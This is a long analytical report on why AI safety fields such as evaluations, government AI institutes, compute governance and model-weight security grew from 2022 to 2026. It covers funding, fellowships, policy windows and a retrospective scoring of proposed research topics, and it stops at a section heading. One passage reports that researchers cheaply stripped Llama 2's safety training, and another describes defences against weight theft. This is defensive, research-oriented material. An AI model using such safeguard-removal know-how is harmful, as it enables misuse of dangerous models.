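Much of what Whittlestone and Clark asked for now exists in at least one country, including technical staff inside government, state-run tests, shared methods and some early warning. Governments have done less with the more modest parts of the proposal, such as continuous checks on products already in use. Both leading institutes have gone further than the proposal's footnote allowed by testing models before release. But they rely on developers' cooperation to do this, so a company could still train a dangerous model without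 telling anyone.

*The Closing Window* (2026), published five years after the original proposal, argues for closing that gap. It calls for laws that would require developers to report model capabilities, accidents and hardware stocks, and that would protect employees who speak out. Without such rules, it warns, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. It concedes that research on how disasters might unfold is at an early stage and that standard tests often miss important abilities, so governments would still need people who could interpret the reports.

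## What drew people and money in

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a year, OpenAI had released GPT-4, hundreds of researchers and executives had warned that AI might cause human extinction, and Britain and the United States had each announced an institute to test AI models. Philanthropic funding and training programmes were expanding over the same period, so it is hard to tell which of these drew people into the three fields.

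Anything that happened after people began entering these fields can't have started the inflow, though it may have sustained it. A cause that affected only one field can't explain why all three grew.

| Candidate cause | Did it come before the inflow? | Which fields did it reach? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023) | Yes for evaluations and institutes, but after the US chip controls | All three, though compute only in part |
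| Open letter (March 2023) and extinction statement (May 2023) | The letter by about a month for the institutes; the statement came after Britain had acted | All three, most clearly the institutes |
| Philanthropic money | Small grants did; most of the money came later | Compute research and evaluations |
| Fellowships and training | Yes, but they trained few people before 2023 | All three |
| Governments and companies with their own aims | Yes for compute; for the institutes, government demand was itself the inflow | All three, for different reasons |

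### New models and public warnings

Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, wrote in GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) that policymakers had "quite abruptly, awakened" to the idea that AI could transform the world. The founding dates in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fit his account for governance but not for technical research. The analysis lists 6 non-technical organisations founded in 2021 or 2022 and 18 founded in 2023 or 2024. The technical count rose only from 23 to 25, so technical research was already expanding fast before most people had used a chatbot. McAleese compiled his lists in 2025 and may have missed organisations that had closed by then. Such omissions would lower the earlier counts in both lists, but only the non-technical count tripled.

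ChatGPT's release is a weaker explanation for the growth of compute governance. The Biden administration announced its chip controls, the largest government step in that field, nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared. The new models probably did influence the later computing thresholds in the executive order of October 2023.

On 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company announced a pause. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and an auditing system, so it touched on all three fields. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind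 and Anthropic signed it.

Britain announced its taskforce about a month after the letter and a month before the statement. Governments rarely commit £100 million within a month, so officials had probably started planning before the letter appeared. The warnings may have mattered more for the summit and the permanent institute that followed in November, because ministers could now talk about extinction without sounding eccentric. Their influence is hard to separate from that of the models, since the letter was partly a reaction to GPT-4 and called on companies to stop building more powerful systems.

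### Philanthropic money

Most of the philanthropic money arrived after the fields had begun to fill. Longterm Wiki, an online compilation of facts about AI safety, reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given about $336 million to AI safety since 2014, including roughly $46 million in 2023. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people raising or donating money, estimates its giving at $400 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. The two sources clearly count differently, since the estimate for 2025 is larger than the wiki's total for all years. The bulletin also warns that many of its numbers are best guesses. Even so, an almost ninefold rise between 2023 and 2025 is probably too large to come only from differences in counting.

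AI's share of the organisation's giving rose too. It was 12% of all grants since 2014, according to the wiki. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, so $400 million for AI would be a little under 40%. Berger also reported that over $200 million of the total came from donors other than Good Ventures, its longtime main funder, more than twice what such donors had given through it the year before.

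The bulletin lists eleven funders, and Coefficient Giving accounted for about 70% of what they gave in 2025. Others are now expanding:

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
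| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Longview's figure for 2026 is roughly double the amount it moved in the first half of the year, so one very large donation could have distorted the figure. Because the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a large stake in OpenAI, its grants are a product of the commercial boom that ChatGPT set off and can't count as a separate cause of what followed.

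The small early grants are a better candidate for what drew people and money in. Open Philanthropy was GovAI's largest funder when GovAI had few others. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists a grant of $50,532 for a workshop where experts in chip design, large models and governance discussed how controlling compute might reduce existential risk. According to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, by 2025 Open Philanthropy was giving $11.5 million over two years to IAPS, which works on compute governance among other subjects.

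Governments, rather than philanthropists, paid for the safety institutes. Britain's initial £100 million was more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave to all AI safety work in 2023.

Grant totals also exaggerate how many people arrived. GovAI's spending rose 96% from 2024 to 2025, from $6.07 million to $11.9 million, while its full-time staff grew by a third, from about 30 to 40. Some of the extra money went to fitting out a new London office and taking on many more fellows. Using GovAI's budget to estimate the field's growth in staff would therefore have given a figure nearly three times too high.

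### Fellowships and training programmes

GovAI's fellows spend three months on a supervised research project and meet people who already work in the field. Heim, who had limited experience, entered the field this way. He became a visiting scholar and then a staff researcher, and within two years GovAI was describing him as a leading figure in AI governance. The figures below come from GovAI's 2023 report, *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

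| Year | Applicants | Fellows | Applicants per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | — | 12 | — |
| 2023 | 670 | 24 | 28 |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 269 |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 222 |

(The director's introduction to the 2025 report gives 74 fellows, not 81.)

The big jump in applicants came in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT came out. Fellows who start in January apply the year before, so some of the 670 had probably applied before ChatGPT's release. People also need time to turn an interest into a career plan. GovAI noticed more mid- and late-career applicants from neighbouring fields in 2024, as we would expect if events were drawing in outsiders. But applying takes little effort, and many of the 18,000 may never have worked in the field even if GovAI had accepted them.

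About 60% of GovAI's alumni are in a longer-term AI governance job a year after they finish. At that rate, 36 of the 60 fellows from 2023 and 2024 would be in such jobs. Judging by the lists compared earlier in this report, the narrow count of governance staff grew by about 340 between 2022 and 2025. The fellowship would therefore account for roughly a tenth of that growth, and less if some fellows would have entered the field without it.

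MATS, a mentoring programme mainly for technical researchers, is much larger. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows in four years and says that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security. That would be around 360 people, more than the roughly 300 by which McAleese's total technical headcount grew in three years. Either he missed many of them or MATS defines safety work more broadly, so adding up graduates can't explain the growth in his count.

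The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the main programme in American policy, placing people in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports $2.9 million of seed funding from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. Horizon helped over 150 people move into technology policy in its first three years, though not all of them work on AI, because it also covers subjects such as biotechnology. According to a job advertisement, MisuJob's *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, Horizon was due to place another 35 fellows in 2026, and staff capacity was the biggest obstacle to further growth.

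MATS has a similar bottleneck. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, by someone who helps build such programmes, applications for its fellowships grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. At those rates, applications would rise nearly sixfold in three years and the number of researchers would roughly double. By 2024 these programmes were turning away most applicants. Events could produce applicants overnight, but only organisations that already existed could supervise them.

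### Governments and companies with their own aims

The last possible explanation is demand from governments and companies. Its timing fits best in compute governance, because of the chip controls. In the other two fields, demand is harder to separate from the inflow of people and money. Governments founded the institutes because they wanted to test models, so saying that the institutes grew because governments wanted them explains little. Companies wanted evaluations partly because of their frontier safety policies, but evaluators had helped design those policies, so some of the demand came from the field itself.

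Garfinkel, GovAI's director, wrote in his letter about 2023 that governments and companies felt pressure to act but were unsure what to do and were struggling to hire experts. His account suggests that the new demand was real but vague. GovAI raises money by arguing that institutions lack expertise, so he had reason to stress the shortage. Better evidence is that the British government borrowed GovAI staff that year to help its science department.

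### Kingdon's policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon offered a theory of how such moments turn into policy. Drawing on interviews with people around the American federal government, he described three processes that mostly run separately. In the first, officials come to see a condition as a problem, often because of a crisis or a striking new statistic. In the second, specialists work on proposals for years, usually without much attention, and the proposals that survive tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to colleagues. The third is politics, which includes elections, changes of minister, public mood and pressure from interest groups.

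Policy changes when a problem, a proposal and favorable politics come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. A new problem or a change in politics opens the window, and it usually closes soon because the government has acted or attention has moved on. There is rarely time to invent a proposal while it is open, so officials take one that already exists. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who put time and reputation into a proposal and wait for a chance to attach it to a problem.

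The British institute fits this pattern of a problem, a proposal and political support coming together. GPT-4 and the warnings about AI gave ministers a problem, and Whittlestone and Clark had published a proposal for government testing in 2021. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, provided the political support because he wanted Britain to lead on AI. The American computing thresholds fit too, since researchers had been writing about compute for several years before an administration needed a rule it could state as a number. Political support changed with the presidency, and the thresholds disappeared even though the models had become more capable.

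Rivalry with China created a different political opening for the chip controls. Evaluations fit this pattern least well, because their first customers were companies, which don't have elections or a civil service. Still, Barnes and her colleagues had a draft agreement ready when companies began looking for one.

Garfinkel's report doesn't fit this account well. He wrote in early 2024 that "concrete policy proposals are in short supply", so specialists hadn't finished developing them when the policy window opened. That might help explain why governments set up testing institutes, which let them act before deciding what to require of anyone.

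### Did pioneers build the fields, or would events have filled them anyway?

One explanation for these fields' growth is that early entrants largely caused it by training the first staff, writing the proposals and persuading funders. Another is that AI was obviously important by 2023, and governments and companies would have hired people to work on it even if a few dozen researchers hadn't started earlier.

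Kingdon's theory can accommodate both explanations, with events determining when a field grows and the people who prepared determining much of what it then does. That seems about right for compute thresholds and frontier safety policies, whose form came from early researchers. But the theory fits too many cases to settle the matter, because after any policy change a historian can usually find a problem, a proposal and some politics.

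The number of American federal lobbyists working on AI grew 2.7-fold between 2022 and 2025, compared with about 3.4-fold for the narrow count of AI governance staff. Safety philanthropists didn't recruit these lobbyists, and no fellowship trained them. The two counts aren't equivalent, but they suggest that much of the growth would have happened without pioneers, though it would have brought in different people, mostly working for companies.

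Participants' accounts differ on whether training programmes made careers and organisations possible or only sped them up. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He is in a good position to know, but without Apollo, some of its clients might have found or founded another evaluator. One respondent in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* thought an outcome might never have happened without the programme, and another thought MATS had sped things up by more than six months. GovAI's alumni credited its fellowship, on average, with raising their impact by 50% and advancing their careers by one year, which implies that they would have reached the same point without it, but later.

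Better evidence would come from the applicants these programmes rejected. When GovAI chose 36 people out of 9,700, it must have turned down many who were almost as good. If 60% of fellows work in AI governance a year later, and so do 45% of those who narrowly missed a place, the programme added about 15 people to the field for every 100 it trained, because the other 45 would have entered anyway. If only 10% of the near-misses work in the field, it added about 50. GovAI has built a database of its alumni's later careers, but nobody seems to have published one for near-misses.

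That comparison can only measure the effect of training. Finding out whether early research changed policy would require internal British and American government papers from 2023 that show which proposals officials saw and who sent them. It would also help to look at subjects that were hit by the same shocks but had no early researchers. If those subjects grew as fast, then early researchers mattered less to the growth of their fields than they think.

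### Why three fields are closer to one observation

The three neglected fields all filled within about three years. They were exposed to the same events, so their growth does not amount to three independent successful predictions by the people who recommended them.

Suppose a neglected field has a one-in-four chance of filling within five years. If three such fields fill independently, all three will fill only one time in 64, so seeing that happen would suggest that whoever picked them was unusually good at spotting fields that would fill. But if a single event with a one-in-four chance fills all three together, the chance that they all fill is one in four, and seeing three full fields is no stronger evidence of that skill than seeing one.

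The truth is probably somewhere in between, and statisticians have a formula for that. If *n* cases have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With three fields and a correlation of 0.8, the answer is 1.15. Nobody can measure *ρ* from three cases, but even a correlation of 0.5 would reduce them to 1.5.

Besides ChatGPT, the fields were linked by their early researchers, many of whom knew one another and drew on the same funder. GovAI's fellows went on to jobs at the British institute, the US Commerce Department and the big AI companies. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, sat on GovAI's board until 2024. The fields also supported one another, because a government institute needs evaluations to run and a compute threshold helps determine which models it should test. The 50 technical staff at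 Britain's AI Security Institute make up half of the evaluators McAleese counted, and they are also part of the growth in government institutes.

Some of the record predates the shocks. The clearest examples are the October 2022 chip controls and the research CSET had been publishing since 2019, which show that a field can fill without a famous chatbot. Barnes's team was testing GPT-4 before its public release, so the team can't have formed in response to that release, though it may have grown because of it.

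McAleese's lists include 23 technical organisations founded in 2021 and 2022, among them Anthropic, Redwood Research and MATS. Their founders acted before most of the public was paying attention, which supports the view that pioneers drew in people and money. But progress in AI also influenced the founders, since OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020 and it had already shocked people who followed the research closely.

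## Research topics proposed in 2021 and 2022, and what became of them

Studying three fields because they filled can't show how often neglected fields fill, a problem statisticians call selection bias. The result would be three out of three whether hardly any neglected fields filled or nearly all did.

Suppose someone picks three neglected fields at random, before knowing which will fill, and the fields fill independently. The chance that all three fill is 1 in 64 if a quarter of such fields fill, and 27 in 64 if three quarters do, so seeing all three fill would favour the higher rate by a factor of 27. But if the person picks only from fields that have already filled, all three are certain to be full at either rate, so we can't learn from them how often neglected fields fill.

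A list written before the outcome was known avoids most of this problem. Two such lists are the research ideas that Anderljung and Carlier compiled at GovAI in June 2021 and the forum post *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* from September 2022.

### The two lists

GovAI's document contains 18 ideas, and nine of them appear in the table below. Three of these concern computing power. Anderljung asked why governments should create public compute funds for academics rather than give researchers money and let them decide how much compute to buy. He also asked whether cloud companies should monitor their customers and restrict some uses. Amazon had dropped the social network Parler in early 2021 after people used it to organise the storming of the US Capitol, but Parler was back with another provider about a month later. Finally, he asked how America and its allies should use their control over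 China's access to advanced chips.

Toby Shevlane proposed two topics. The first concerned structured access, in which a developer lets people use a model through a controlled interface but keeps the model itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. He suggested studying the laboratories that print DNA to order, some of which screen customers' orders. The second was a history of impact statements. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors in 2020 to discuss the wider effects of their research, but in 2021 it switched to a checklist that let them say they hadn't.

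Anderljung asked whether strict Californian rules on AI would spread to other places, as the state's car emissions standards had. The economist Anton Korinek proposed measuring how particular uses of AI affect workers and inequality. Waqar Zaidi asked how far American nuclear strategists had influenced policy in the early Cold War, and Ben Garfinkel asked what people who worry about AI could learn from those who had feared extinction from nanotechnology in the 1980s and 1990s.

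The 2022 post listed five kinds of technical work whose progress is easy to follow: devices on chips that track or limit large training runs, detection of hidden data centres by their heat or radio emissions, security of model weights, technical standards, and forecasting of AI progress. It presented such work as neglected much more plainly than Anderljung and Carlier's list did, stressing how few people did it and urging readers to join them. Anderljung and Carlier didn't call their questions top priorities, and said the ideas weren't necessarily original.

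*AI Governance Needs Technical Work* later added four kinds of work that the original had "under-emphasized or missed", including model evaluations. In September 2022, then, a well-informed writer gave little space to a field that began growing rapidly within months. The table includes only the original five kinds of work, because adding evaluations would reintroduce hindsight.

### How the fourteen topics fared

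A topic counts here as "filled" if by 2025 or 2026 it had a dedicated organisation, a government programme, or at least ten full-time people. It counts as "partly filled" if people visibly work on it, but only as part of something else or through proposals that aren't yet in force. It would count as "thin" if there were good evidence that almost nobody works on it, and it counts as "unclear" if the evidence doesn't support any of the other labels.

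| Topic | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compute funds | Filled | The US, UK and EU have public computing programmes |
| Cloud providers | Partly | Researchers have proposed reporting duties, but President Trump revoked the order that covered large clusters |
| China's access to chips | Filled | The US has restricted exports since October 2022 |
| Structured access | Partly | Developers already sell access this way, and US agencies warn of copying through outputs |
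| Impact statements | Unclear | NeurIPS loosened its rule in 2021 |
| Spread of California's rules | Unclear | Other states pass AI laws, but there is no count of people who study the spread |
| AI and inequality | Unclear | Inequality is an old subject, with no separate count for advanced AI |
| Nuclear strategists | Unclear | One historian could do the work |
| Nanotechnology fears | Unclear | One historian could do the work |
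| On-chip devices | Partly | Designs exist and a bill would require location checks, but nobody has tested the harder mechanisms at scale |
| Hidden data centres | Unclear | One institute has a team on verification in general |
| Security of model weights | Filled | A task force, a start-up and company teams work on it |
| Technical standards | Filled | The US AI testing centre drafts guides to measurement |
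| AI forecasting | Filled | Epoch AI measures trends in AI |

Several of these marks are debatable. Structured access could count as filled, because selling models through an interface is now a large business. But Shevlane also wanted to prevent customers from reverse-engineering a model through the interface, and that problem is unsolved. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accuse Chinese companies of training their own models on the outputs of American ones.

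Forecasting counts as filled because one dedicated organisation is enough. It might not have counted on headcount alone, since the 80,000 Hours range for the number of hardware-focused forecasters in 2023 started well below ten. Standards also count as filled, because the American centre still publishes drafts despite its troubles.

Of the proposed topics, the detection of hidden data centres is the hardest to assess. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that regulators had no way to verify whether someone was training a large model. Lisa Thiergart founded a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that works on verifying international agreements, according to her staff profile at the Institute for Security and Technology. That subject is much broader than finding a building by its heat or radio emissions, so the team's existence doesn't show whether anyone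 is working on the narrower problem.

#### The share that filled

Five of the fourteen topics (36%) filled, three partly filled, and six are unclear. The percentage includes the unclear topics because filled fields leave laws, organisations and press releases as evidence, and empty fields are much harder to document. Excluding the unclear topics would give a misleading figure of 63% (five of eight). No topic is marked "thin", because a lack of published headcounts isn't evidence that few people work on it.

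It is safer to give a range, from the figure if none of the unclear topics filled to the figure if all of them did.

| Topics counted | Lowest share filled | Highest share filled |
|---|---|---|
| All fourteen | 5 of 14 (36%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Without the two that governments or researchers had already taken up by 2021 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Without the five that belong to compute governance | 3 of 9 (33%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |

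The second row leaves out two topics that were already getting attention in 2021: China's access to chips and compute funds. China's access to chips was already the best-studied compute topic. Congress had asked a task force to consider a national research cloud, and the EU and Britain were considering similar schemes. The third row leaves out all topics from fields that we already knew had filled.

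The lower figures are probably closer to the truth. The history of nanotechnology fears, for example, is unlikely to have an institute devoted to it. Of the six topics, inequality is the most likely to have filled, because many economists could study it without having heard of GovAI. If it were the only one of the six that had filled, the share would be 6 of 14, or 43%.

The marking rule also works badly for some topics. Anderljung and Carlier included projects that one person could finish in a few months, and Garfinkel thought a researcher could make significant progress on nanotechnology just by interviewing people who took part in the debates. A good book might settle such a question even if ten people never work in the field. All five filled topics involve continuing work that governments or companies can use, whereas several of the unclear ones are questions that someone could answer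 once.

Five of the 14 topics filled, but the sample is small. If it were a random sample of independent cases, that result would be compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 16% to 61%. The real uncertainty is wider because the same events affected most of the topics. Using only half of GovAI's ideas may also have raised the share that filled. The other nine included mind-reading technology, investment bubbles and nuclear safety in China. If none of the nine filled, the share falls to 5 of 23, or 22%.

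The lists also came from people in the field. Anderljung went on to work on compute governance, and Lennart Heim and Girish Sastry, who later led the 2024 report on computing power, gave feedback on the 2022 post. People tend to propose work that they or their colleagues are about to do. The topics they propose may therefore fill more often than the average neglected topic, even when the list was written before the outcome was known.

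### Security of model weights, a fourth field that filled

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and can also remove its safety training. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, said his group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), he argued that even a well-aligned model would therefore be dangerous in the wrong hands.

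#### From a failed job search to a few dozen staff

The neglect claim goes back to a failed job search. Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time information security expert in February 2018 and still hadn't found one when two of its staff wrote about the problem in 2019. Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), in *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, explained that good candidates could earn six- or seven-figure salaries elsewhere, often managing large teams, and that an unusual job with a funder would do less for their careers. ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk.)

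They estimated demand at about 3 to 15 security experts focused on catastrophic risk, mostly in AI. They also made a forecast that can be checked, which few claims of neglect include. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 experts within ten years, and at least plausible that it would exceed 75.

One reader replied that hiring security consultants had been no harder than other hiring. The post's writers answered that they meant people who could plan against targeted attacks by states, not people who could secure an ordinary server. By their account, very few of the many people in information security did this work. Another reader said the post had led them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google.

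The field was still tiny in 2022, when Anthropic's security team consisted of Ladish and one colleague, both part-time. That May, Ladish and Heim renewed the 2019 appeal in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. In April 2023 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths*, called the path underrated and reported that AI companies had trouble filling these jobs. For the wider profession, it cited an official projection that the number of information security analysts in America would grow by 35% from 2021 to 2031.

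By February 2024, according to Ladish, Anthropic's team had grown to a few dozen people and was due to double soon. If those people count as working on catastrophic risk, demand passed 25 within five years, half the time Zabel and Muehlhauser had allowed. But a security engineer at an AI company may just want an interesting job with good pay, and nobody has published a count of these engineers by motive.

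#### What the newcomers are trying to build

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research institute RAND gave the field a common security scale with five levels, each defined by the attackers that a company should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Opportunists, such as ordinary ransomware gangs |
| 3 | Skilled criminal groups and some insiders |
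| 4 | Moderate efforts by states |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In March 2025 a group of engineers and security strategists founded a task force to make the highest security level, SL5, achievable by 2028 or 2029. The task force's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It would cut the developer's main network off from the outside world and keep the model weights in enclaves within that network. Each enclave would sit inside one building and have a physical limit on how fast data could leave.

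The limit helps because weights are large files. If a model takes up *S* bits and data can leave at *b* bits per second, copying it takes

*t* = *S*/*b*

seconds. Suppose the model is one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second needs about 13 minutes. At one megabit per second, the same theft takes about 93 days, which gives the defenders much longer to notice.

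But the limit also slows legitimate work. Companies that train one model across several sites have to move large amounts of data between them, and according to the draft, the limit might make such training infeasible. One speculative alternative is to carry the data between buildings once a day on encrypted drives.

Other requirements depend on people outside the AI companies. Chips would have to protect the weights even from someone who had taken over the rest of the computer, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of that protection. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies need to request them well in advance. Companies also lack a government's powers to investigate staff, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private background checks can be good enough.

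This work overlaps with two other topics in the table. Tamper-resistant chips that can prove what code they are running would also be useful for on-chip governance. The draft's radio shielding, however, could make hidden data centres harder to detect by their emissions.

The field easily meets the marking rule, but its size is uncertain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* names six staff and puts the number of participants at about 50. By March 2026 the technical group alone had 100 people, including engineers from AI companies and government specialists. Most presumably have other full-time jobs. If all 100 gave the task force half a day a week, a hypothetical figure, their time would equal that of ten full-time staff.

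The task force has since become a laboratory with its own chief executive. It is building mock data centres and supervising trainees, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*. The field has also attracted investors. Irregular, the company that built the misconfigured tests for Anthropic, began in 2023 as Pattern Labs and raised $80 million in September 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025).

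#### More people, but little visible progress up the scale

In early 2024 Ladish guessed that most leading AI companies were between levels 2 and 3. The speaker in *Security*, a later talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, thought most were just finishing level 2 and solidly reaching level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarised the story and Anthropic's objection that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

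That is a fair objection, and three outside judgements can't establish a precise trend. But in its August risk report, Anthropic treated state hackers with previously unknown exploits as outside the scope of its safeguards, and said no leading developer was secure enough against them. Nobody seems to claim either company has reached level 4.

Ladish expected commercial incentives to get companies to level 3, and perhaps some of them to level 4. Companies may have too little reason to go further. He guessed that level 5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and a company that paid for it would fall behind competitors that didn't. He also cited RAND's view that the necessary research might take as long as five years.

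In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for remedies in seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and health care. They compared four options for AI. Legally binding standards with inspections would give the most security and burden companies the most. Rules for federal suppliers and an industry-run certificate would rank lower on both measures, and voluntary cooperation would rank lowest. America relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report how they protected their models' weights, but it is no longer in force. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach that level, the highest on the scale.

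*We need non cybersecurity people* describes the experience of a longtime mentor on technology careers. After effective altruists began paying more attention to AI security, so many asked about retraining in cybersecurity that the mentor started warning of an oversupply and recommending work on technology infrastructure instead. Rarer backgrounds are still in demand. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a call for people to lead new projects, asks for experience of building facilities at level 5 or auditing high-risk sites. Very few people have built a data centre meant to keep out a hostile state, while someone who retrains in general security today will probably have many competitors for the same jobs.

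## How expected newcomers change the value of entering early

Someone who hears that a field is short of people and spends two years retraining for it will find that the field has changed by the time she joins. How much less valuable her work is by then depends on how fast the field grew, how steeply returns diminish as more people join, and whether the people who entered first caused the growth.

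### Counting the people who will come

A common assumption is that a field's yearly output grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it, so that each doubling of staff adds the same amount. If *n* people produce ln(*n*) in a year, one more person adds

ln(*n* + 1) − ln(*n*) = ln(1 + 1/*n*) ≈ 1/*n*.

The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between results are meaningful. 80,000 Hours' formula has the same 1/*n* term, but people usually set *n* to today's headcount, which will change over the course of a career.

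Take a field of 15 people, about the size of compute governance in mid-2023, and let it double every year. Four years' work from the start adds

1/15 + 1/30 + 1/60 + 1/120 = 0.125.

If the field had stayed at today's headcount of 15, the same four years of work would have added 4/15, or 0.267. The newcomers therefore cut the value of the work to 47% of that figure. Someone who first retrains for two years joins a field of 60, and her four years add 0.031, or 12% of the same figure.

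| Growth of the field | Four years' work, starting now | Four years' work, after two years of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 (100%) | 0.267 (100%) |
| 50% a year | 0.160 (60%) | 0.071 (27%) |
| 100% a year | 0.125 (47%) | 0.031 (12%) |

AI governance as a whole probably grew at about the rate in the middle row between 2022 and 2025.

An entrant rarely knows whether her field will fill. Of the fourteen topics proposed in 2021 and 2022, five clearly did. If a field has a 5 in 14 chance of doubling every year and otherwise stays at 15 people, starting now is worth 81% of the static figure on average, and starting after two years is worth 68%. The average has to be taken over 1/*n*, where *n* is the headcount; averaging the headcounts first would give 63% instead of 81%. Cotton-Barratt (2015) makes the same point about a similar model in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. But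 a person who retrains because everyone is talking about a shortage has probably not picked a field at random, so her field's chance of filling is likely higher than 5 in 14.

### Why logarithms, and what changes without them

To argue for logarithmic returns, Cotton-Barratt imagines a field with many separate problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude. Roughly as many take between 10 and 100 hours, say, as take between 100 and 1,000. If people solve the easy ones first, and the hard ones are no more valuable on average, each tenfold increase in total effort produces roughly the same benefit.

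He also used a spreadsheet to model a less orderly case, in which people work simultaneously on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Under logarithmic returns, doubling total effort halves the value of the next unit. In the spreadsheet, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort reduced that value by a factor of only about 1.4, or 1.9 with 200 problems. He expected the approximation to be worst near the beginning or end of a field, which is a problem because the beginning is when people call a field neglected. Cotton-Barratt's *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) cites data on drug approvals, industrial experience curves and the history of research to support the general pattern.

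According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy tends to treat returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modelled GiveWell's returns with a gentler curve, in which the next dollar is worth 1/*x*^0.375, where *x* is the money already spent. If returns to people in the doubling field followed that curve, starting now would be worth 71% of the static figure instead of 47%, and starting after two years would be worth 42%.

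The example also assumes that the field starts afresh every year. That suits recurring work, such as testing each new model as it comes out, but not a one-off problem, such as how to make a chip that its owner can't tamper with, because work on it accumulates. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt models one-off problems by valuing one more unit of work at 1/*x*, where *x* is the total work done by the time the solution is needed.

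Suppose they need it in six years. The doubling field will have put in 945 person-years by then, so four years of one person's work add 4/945, or 0.0042. In a field that stayed at 15 people, they would add 4/90, or 0.044. The newcomers reduce the value by about 90%, a much bigger loss than before. But it no longer matters when the four years fall. A person who retrains first contributes as much as one who starts at once, as long as both finish before the deadline. So for a one-off problem, expected newcomers are a reason to consider a different problem, but not a reason to start sooner.

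### Bringing the growth forward

All these sums assume that the entrant has no effect on how many others come. Pioneers usually hope to have one. In the doubling field, a pioneer who brought the whole growth path forward by one month would multiply the headcount at every later date by 2^(1/12). Yearly output would rise by

ln(2)/12 ≈ 0.058,

which comes to 0.23 over four years. That is nearly twice the 0.125 from her own direct work. She would match her direct work by bringing growth forward by only 16 or 17 days.

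One person can bring a field's growth forward by more than a month if the field grows because of the people already in it, so that a field 1% larger today stays 1% larger. An extra person among 15 who attracts newcomers as well as her colleagues do then makes the field about 6.7% larger for good, and a field that doubles every year takes about five weeks to grow that much. On this assumption, the discount for expected newcomers disappears, because she adds about 1/15 in each of the four years, or 0.267 in all, the same as if the field had never grown.

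This result depends on what causes the growth and whether it continues. If a field doubles because of an outside event, such as the release of ChatGPT, one more pioneer may hardly change its size. If the field stops growing at 60 people, a one-month head start makes no difference after it reaches that size, and is worth 0.116 over the four years. Direct work in the same field is worth 0.133, so in this case the pioneer adds more by doing the work herself than by recruiting others.

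### Ord on the timing of work

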